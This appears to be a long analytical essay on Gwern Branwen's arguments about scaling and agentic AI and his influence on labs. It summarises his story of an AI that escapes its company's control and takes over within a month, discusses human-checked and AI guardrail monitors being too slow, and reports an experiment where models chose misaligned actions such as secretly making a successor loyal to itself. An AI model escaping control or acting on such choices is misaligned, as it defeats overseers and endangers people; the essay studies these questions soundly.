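Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, made the main economic case against Gwern's view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected narrow systems to outcompete agents despite the benefits of agency. AI would consist of many services, each with a limited job such as translating, designing circuits or developing new services. Together, he argued, they could do whatever a general agent could, without any one system pursuing long-term goals.

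Branwen's essay quotes a counterargument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thought it infeasible to write special software for every task in a modern economy because the tasks would change before anybody finished. Drexler would reply that automated development can keep up. Buyers have so far preferred general models that can do many jobs, which counts against Drexler's forecast. But companies often give those models limited tasks and restricted permissions, so he has been closer to right about how people would use AI than about how they would build it.

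The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that people will build useful agents, but thinks their intelligence comes from pretraining. He compares a pretrained model to a forklift that does the heavy lifting. He estimated that pretraining accounted for 99.9% of the compute in a system like GPT-3.5, and that a light adapter turned the pretrained model into a chatbot. Nobody could train a model for trillions of steps if it had to act and wait for a reward at each one.

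This is closer to Branwen's view than it looks, because his own essay calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". Barak's 99.9% is a poor guide to more recent models. Reinforcement learning produced much of their improvement, but they still start from a pretrained predictor. If the predictor is just a forklift, developers could keep it and be much more careful about what they attach to it.

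### Is a text predictor already an agent?

In "It From Byte", an appendix to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen argues that a language model trained on human writing learns to imitate agents, because people with goals wrote the text. A suitable prompt then makes it behave like one. His example is SayCan, a Google system in which a language model directs a robot. When asked to fetch a can of Coke, the system plans the steps and often succeeds. If critics refuse to call this an agent, he says, they need another word for such systems so that everyone can discuss the dangers.

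He also suggests, much more speculatively, that removing all human text from the training data might not prevent agency from emerging. Treating a system as if it had a goal can reduce the computation needed to predict it, even when it has none. Physicists, for example, can work out the path of a light ray by looking for the quickest route, without following it step by step. A network that models only Pluto's orbit doesn't need this method, but one trained on thousands of different systems might learn a general routine of identifying the system, finding the quantity it minimises, and working out what happens next. Branwen suspects that agency could emerge from this, though he can't say how much data it would take.

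That last step is weak, because a physicist who calculates the quickest route for light doesn't start wanting the light to arrive. At most, the argument shows that a model trained on physics might contain a planning routine that somebody could use for another purpose.

Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models, objected to Branwen's description of GPT as an agent that only cares about playing roles. Janus found this as unnatural as describing physics as an agent that only cares about evolving the universe correctly, and compared the extra agent to an epicycle, one of the circles astronomers added to make Earth-centred models fit the planets' observed motions. Branwen replied that his description was the simpler one, more like putting the Sun at the centre.

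Janus had better evidence than the analogy. GPT-3 correctly sorted lists of five numbers 28% of the time when the prompt described the task in plain English, but 76% of the time when the prompt looked like Python documentation. A single actor that wanted to play every role well should have used the better method for both prompts. But Janus expected larger models to be more unified, so this may be weak evidence about current ones.

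Part of the disagreement is about what "agent" means. A LessWrong reader complained that language models had shown surprisingly little agency, since they responded to a prompt and then stopped. Branwen answered that the models made plans without being asked and could control robots with no extra training. Both observations can be true, because being able to plan is different from having a lasting goal. Developers can sell a model that plans but has no lasting goal, but a takeover needs both in some form.

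### What developers built

Branwen was right about the commercial pressure. People began using GPT-3 to control web browsers almost as soon as OpenAI opened access to it in 2020. The leading labs now train models by reinforcement learning on tasks such as fixing software, and sell them as agents that run programs, read the results and try again.

The evaluator METR tracks AI agents' progress with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 METR put the best model's horizon at about an hour and found that horizons had been doubling about every seven months. Growth has sped up since then. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November 2026, gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months on its largely software-based tasks, and a horizon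 of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. This is strong evidence that agents can do long stretches of work, but weaker evidence that companies can do without human checks, because a model still fails half the time on tasks at its time horizon.

The most prominent attempt to revive the tool idea comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain its data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving probabilities for its answers. To avoid the problem in "It From Byte", it would treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and would not learn to talk like the writer.

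Branwen's economic argument still applies, since customers who want a job done will prefer a system that does it. Bengio's partial answer is to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. A guardrail can work at machine speed, so Amdahl's law is much less of a problem than for a human reviewer. But the guardrail has to understand what the agent is doing, and it may struggle to do so if Branwen is right that acting makes systems smarter.

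### The takeover story

Branwen's 2022 short story, *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, dramatizes many of these arguments. A researcher at a company called MoogleBook starts an automated search for better learning algorithms, then goes to a bar. The search produces an unusually good model, which develops a concept of itself. Its training text includes an old web page about Clippy, an evil AI that wants to make paperclips, and the model notices that Clippy's situation resembles its own.

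At first, the AI in the story thinks there is only about a 0.001% chance that it is Clippy. But it imagines Clippy winning such a large reward that even this small chance affects its choices. It starts to act a little more like Clippy, then treats its own behaviour as evidence that it is Clippy. It escapes the company's control and takes over the world within a month. The story's chapters run from "1 Second" to "1 Century".

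The tool debate is part of the plot. MoogleBook includes reinforcement learning tasks because agents are more useful to it than tools. The government has a larger and much safer AI, which divides its work among many weaker models so that humans can inspect the messages between them. It detects the threat, but the human checks that keep it safe also slow it down, and people are still auditing its warning when the enemy strikes. Branwen mentions Amdahl's law in this scene.

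Branwen wrote *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* to help readers imagine a hard takeoff, in which an AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful within hours to weeks. The story uses only known kinds of neural network and scaling effects, so readers can't object that such an AI would need some undiscovered invention. Many of the technical details link to real papers, but the site hides the links at first. In the LessWrong discussion of the story, Branwen said he wanted readers to dismiss the details as made-up technobabble, then go back and find the research behind them. He admitted that he might be greatly overestimating how many would bother.

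One commenter did take the references seriously, but couldn't work out how the fictional model was built. The researcher is running an evolutionary search, which tries random changes and keeps the ones that work, but other passages seem to describe ordinary training. The commenter asked whether the plot needed both, or whether a gigantic GPT would have done just as well. The story also credits the model's sudden insight to grokking, though any other sudden gain would have had the same effect, so on this reading the plot doesn't need some of the citations.

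That criticism is fair for a story presented as technically grounded, but it doesn't necessarily make the scenario less plausible. If a gigantic GPT would be enough, the plot needs fewer assumptions than Branwen gave it. Other readers compared the mass of links to a Gish gallop, the debating trick of burying an opponent in weak arguments. One complained that a link to DeepMind's MuZero didn't support the claim that a network can learn to search ahead internally. Nostalgebraist defended the link, at least in part, on the grounds that MuZero's network learns to predict the results of an explicit search and might learn to do something similar itself.

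When another critic called a mistake in the story's cryptocurrency unrealistic, Branwen replied at length that such projects make absurd and expensive mistakes all the time. Another reader asked how the AI could manufacture anything new without first building factories, which is harder to answer. The phrase "known methods" fits the story's neural networks much better than the nanomachines that appear near the end.

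A commenter on *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The Narrative*, a LessWrong critique, found it somewhat implausible that one engineer could train such a powerful general model before there were many specialised ones, unless regulation had held them back. This objection recalls Drexler. The story does include a reporting rule for large training runs, and the researcher's run stays under the limit.

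The takeover depends on the luckiest event in the plot, which also fits worst with Branwen's own views. The story's researchers believed, from their scaling laws, that a model would have to be at least 100 times larger than the biggest existing ones to develop this concept of itself. The small model develops it through a bit of luck and unusually stable training. Somebody who trusts smooth scaling curves should find this the least convincing moment in the story.

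### Does reading about bad AI make a model worse?

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a milder version of Clippy's origin in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text, filtered to remove most discussion of AI. For the other two, they added synthetic documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1% of the total. These documents described AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one version, and behaving well in such situations for the other.

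They then gave each model 4,174 scenarios and asked it to choose between two actions in each. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could secretly make the successor loyal to it. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to 2,671 of the scenarios, which were drawn from articles and similar sources. The other 1,503, drawn from textbooks, tested whether the effect extended to situations the documents didn't cover.

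| Training text | Misaligned choices, matched scenarios | Misaligned choices, unmatched scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding stories of bad behaviour made the model slightly worse on similar scenarios and had no effect on the rest, which is weak support for the Clippy mechanism. The model trained on filtered text made far fewer misaligned choices on both sets of scenarios, which is better evidence that ordinary text about AI does some harm. But the filter also removed neutral discussion, so the result doesn't show that stories about evil AI were responsible.

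The large effect came from the good examples. When the story first appeared, a LessWrong reader suggested flooding the Internet with plausible stories about friendly AI for a future model to identify with. Another replied that this would fail because the fictional model copies Clippy to get reward, and being friendly would not earn it a comparable reward. Tice and colleagues found that something close to the first reader's plan worked well, and that much of the benefit survived later training. After the same further training, and when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

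After the same training, the model whose earlier training data described bad behaviour was less misaligned than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure may have made the behaviour easier to train away. All of these models are small by current standards, and they only chose between written answers, with no chance to carry them out.

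## How far did the essays influence LessWrong and the AI labs?

The labs did much of what Branwen expected, but OpenAI believed in scaling before he wrote about it. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he credits the belief to Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist, Dario Amodei, who led the work on GPT-3, and others there. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that he had noticed the pattern at Baidu in 2014, when speech-recognition networks kept improving as he made them larger and gave them more data. In 2018 Amodei, Danny Hernandez and other colleagues published a study of the compute used in the largest training runs. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hernandez helped show that this compute had grown tenfold a year between 2012 and 2017.

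Branwen's essay on scaling can't have given OpenAI's leaders the idea, because they had it before the essay was published. In the summer of 2019, OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever said, "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things." He thought the ideas behind neural networks had existed for years, and that researchers had lacked data, compute and, finally, the conviction that combining them would work. By then OpenAI had also created a for-profit arm, which Branwen explains as a way to pay for scaling.

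AI lab researchers also influenced Branwen. He told Patel that he used to follow the blog of Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Legg expected the first generalist system around 2019, somewhat human-like agents around 2025, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, by 2030. When Branwen saw the GPT-3 paper's chart of learning from examples, he decided that Legg, Moravec and Kurzweil had been right. Then he saw people on Twitter saying the paper showed how badly scaling worked, which he said made him "so angry I had to write all this up."

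### Readers who changed course

Sholto Douglas gives the clearest testimony from a lab. He was a management consultant at McKinsey who had failed to get into the graduate programmes he wanted, so he did his own robotics research most nights. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Branwen's essay left him "completely scaling-pilled". He concluded that the way to solve robotics was to scale up large models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images, and he got a grant of computing time from Google to try it. James Bradbury, then at Google, noticed the questions Douglas was asking online and got in touch, and Google hired him. By the time of a follow-up episode, Douglas was at Anthropic, working on scaling reinforcement learning.

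This is good evidence because Douglas names the essay and says what he did differently after reading it. However, he was recalling its effect years later, and he already thought AI was one of the best ways to influence the future. The essay changed what he worked on, but he might well have reached a lab without it.

In a 2020 LessWrong discussion, another reader told Branwen that "AI anxiety" had first appeared in their diary on 3 June that year, next to a link to his May newsletter, which contained his piece on GPT-3. The reader thought that many AI safety researchers had been preparing for a hypothetical kind of AI instead of the language models that companies were building. Others replied that there were still good reasons to do the older kind of work. For example, a researcher might think that language models were nearly impossible to make safe, and so concentrate on scenarios where AGI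 arrives later by another route.

The essay on tool AI also influenced a LessWrong writer, who said at the start of a series of posts on agency that it, "more than anything else, inspired my current views". Critics thought the case for AI risk didn't explain why anyone should expect AIs to pursue goals of their own, and the series tried to explain this. The writer argued that human-level agents would beat teams of humans and tools in every important competition, and that training might produce agents even when developers weren't trying to make them. The writer never finished the series, having decided that other people were already publishing good work along the same lines.

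There is little documented evidence of influence beyond these cases. In the November 2024 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Gwern*, Patel introduces Branwen as someone who has "deeply influenced the people building AGI", but he doesn't name any of them. Patel knew of at least one, Douglas, who had told him his story earlier that year.

EleutherAI is a possible second example, though its members' own accounts give other reasons for starting it. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it in July 2020 to build an open copy of GPT-3, and Branwen was around in its early days. In a light-hearted history, EleutherAI (2021) traces the project to an exchange on a chat server about a paper that made training very large models look almost feasible. Branwen appears in the history when Black welcomes him to "the tensorflow mesh wastelands", a reference to the software they were struggling with. Leahy recalled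 in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 033* that the project began as a bit of a joke among friends who were talking about GPT-3. In the history, EleutherAI complains, much as Branwen did, that the rest of the field was unimpressed by GPT-3, but its members seem to have already held that view rather than got it from him.

### Did OpenAI speed up the race?

Branwen also influenced LessWrong as someone to argue with. Nostalgebraist set out the case that language models would lead to AGI so that he could dispute its last step, and he named Branwen and bmk, an EleutherAI member, as people who had made that case. The most consequential argument was about whether OpenAI was speeding up a dangerous race, and both sides had to deal with comments Branwen had made in 2020.

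In July 2020, Andy Jones's *Are We in an AI Overhang?* warned that GPT-3 could trigger projects a hundred times larger at companies like Google and Facebook within months. A reader asked why Google, whose researchers had invented the Transformer, hadn't already trained such a model in secret. Branwen answered, in nearly the same words as his essay, that Google Brain and DeepMind had the money but didn't believe in scaling.

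One commenter wasn't sure that this answer should get much attention, because OpenAI seemed more altruistic than most AI groups and Branwen had written "essentially a persuasive essay for why other groups should compete with them". Another replied that any technology executive could wonder why a competitor had an ability their own company lacked, and that OpenAI had done far more than Branwen had to alert its rivals by letting outsiders use GPT-3. A third thought that having the idea was very different from acting on it, and said that carmakers had known for 15 years that electric cars were the future but most had been slow to build them.

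The dispute continued in a LessWrong thread about OpenAI's effect on existential risk. OpenAI's defender there argued that using as much compute as possible now would leave fewer surprises for later. The defender also argued that OpenAI had brought larger models forward by a few years at most, since models were growing anyway. NVIDIA had trained one with 8.3 billion parameters almost as an afterthought, and Microsoft had one with 17 billion.

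A critic answered that early spending prevents later surprises only if the gains from scaling run out before AGI. The critic also relied on Branwen's comment to argue that if nobody else with enough money was interested, much larger models would probably not have appeared for years. The critic said anyone who disagreed should show where Branwen was wrong.

Branwen joined in, arguing that a few years would decide who reached AGI first and were a large part of the time left for people who expected AGI soon. He doubted that competition would have pushed other companies into scaling quickly, since many firms could have used neural networks to beat their rivals long before AlexNet but hadn't. His opponent accepted that the delay could change who built AGI, but not that it would give safety researchers much more time. The opponent wrote that it would be better for OpenAI to build AGI in 2024 than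 for someone else to build it in 2026.

Later events don't settle this. Branwen was right that rivals were slow at first, but both Google labs had changed their minds by the time of *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, so their reluctance was easier to overcome than he had thought. Still, they changed after seeing GPT-3, and nobody knows how long they would have waited without it. If they would have waited several years, OpenAI sped up the race considerably.

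Branwen's own contribution is a separate question. His essay quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought the only secret about the atomic bomb worth keeping was that it could be built. Wiener argued that scientists are about halfway to solving a problem once they know it has an answer. His argument supports the worry about publicity, but OpenAI gave the secret away by publishing the GPT-3 paper. Branwen then told readers why the result mattered and which companies were failing to act on it.

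The investment also began before he wrote. Nat Friedman, then head of GitHub, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that GPT-3 "really blew my mind" and that he decided to build products with it, which led to the coding assistant Copilot. Microsoft, GitHub's owner, had invested about $1 billion in OpenAI a year before GPT-3 came out. Friedman credits that decision to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and Sam Altman. Branwen may have added to the race by drawing in people like Douglas, but there is little reason to think he started it.

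### Similar ideas

Many later works resemble Branwen's, but resemblance is much weaker evidence of influence. The website If Anyone Builds It accompanies a 2025 book on AI risk by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its page *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that labs are building agents because customers and investors want them, and that AIs tend to behave more like agents as training makes them more effective. This is close to Branwen's case against tool AI, but the page doesn't mention him. Yudkowsky co-founded the institute that Karnofsky criticised in 2012, so he had been in this debate from the start and didn't need to get the argument from Branwen.

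In a different LessWrong post on agency, the writer does name Branwen, agrees with him and adds another reason. An AI that can set its own subgoals can split a hard problem into parts and work backwards from the goal. Developers will therefore want that ability, even though such an AI might choose to stop people from interfering. Branwen's essay was at least a starting point for the post, but the writer doesn't say it changed their mind.

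Branwen now recommends two well-known works at the top of *The Scaling Hypothesis*. *Situational Awareness* (2024) is a series of essays in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, extrapolates from trends in compute and algorithms to AGI around 2027. *AI 2027* (2025) is a detailed scenario in which AIs take over AI research and soon become far more capable than people. The first clearly resembles Branwen's scaling essay, and the second his takeover story. But his recommendation shows only that he thinks highly of them, and anyone who took the published scaling curves seriously in 2024 could have made a similar extrapolation.

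The same caution applies to "Slowing Moore's Law", an essay Branwen began about a decade before governments took much interest in controlling AI chips. He was thinking about brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. This would take enormous computing power and so depend on ever more advanced chip factories. He thought these factories, which are extremely expensive, were vulnerable to governments but not to terrorists, and concluded that regulating them internationally could delay brain emulation.

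Proposals to regulate AI through compute rest on much the same facts. Advanced chips are easier to track than ideas or software because only a few companies can make them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. Those controls are meant to hold back one country, whereas Branwen was considering how to slow the technology everywhere. Anybody who studies the chip industry can see how concentrated it is, so policymakers could have reached the idea without him.

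### His later views

Branwen now expects AGI much sooner than he once did. He told Patel that between 2005 and 2010 he had expected it well after 2050, and that from 2012 his estimate fell by about two years every year. When big reinforcement learning projects after AlphaGo failed to solve hard problems outside games, he began to think he had overreacted, until the GPT models revived the excitement. By August 2024, when they recorded the interview, he considered 2028, which he called Anthropic's timeline, a good starting point for his personal plans, though this wasn't quite a prediction. He reasoned that he would lose little if the date was wrong, since he could describe a project now and carry it out himself later if no AI had done so.

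He expected companies to automate their junior jobs first and work upwards, until human executives oversaw firms made of AIs. He thought these firms would beat firms with no humans, because AIs would be too short-sighted to carry out a new long-term strategy. Successful groups of AIs might become the unit of competition. A company could copy a whole department, including its programmer, manager and lawyer, then vary the copies and keep whichever worked best.

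In the interview, Branwen still described reinforcement learning as a little extra training on top of a model that had already learned from data. He gave it a much larger role a few months later, after OpenAI had released its reasoning model o1. In a LessWrong comment of January 2025, he argued that much of o1's value lay in producing training data for its successor. When o1 solves a problem, developers can cut out the dead ends and train the next model on the clean solution. The next model then needs less searching to solve similar problems and can attempt harder ones. He was mildly surprised that OpenAI sold access to the strongest version of o1 instead of using the computing power to produce training data.

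In the same month, DeepSeek described a related method, in which it trained smaller models on solutions written by its reasoning model R1. That supports the first half of Branwen's argument, that one model's reasoning can be used to train another. It is weaker support for the idea that each generation can keep producing a better one, because the new models were smaller than R1. Sutskever seems less confident that scale will be enough. He told Patel in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that a new age of research would follow.

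Branwen told Patel that anyone without a job at a leading lab or one of a few other key roles has an influence on AI that "rounds off to 0". That would include Branwen himself. The main exception he sees is writing, because labs train their models on what people publish. His example was Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* journalist who published a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's chatbot Sydney in 2023. According to Branwen, later models from several companies treated Roose badly because they had learned about him from the coverage. A single anecdote can't show how much one writer's work affects a model. The experiment by Tice and colleagues makes it more plausible that published writing influences models, but they added far more text than any one person could write.
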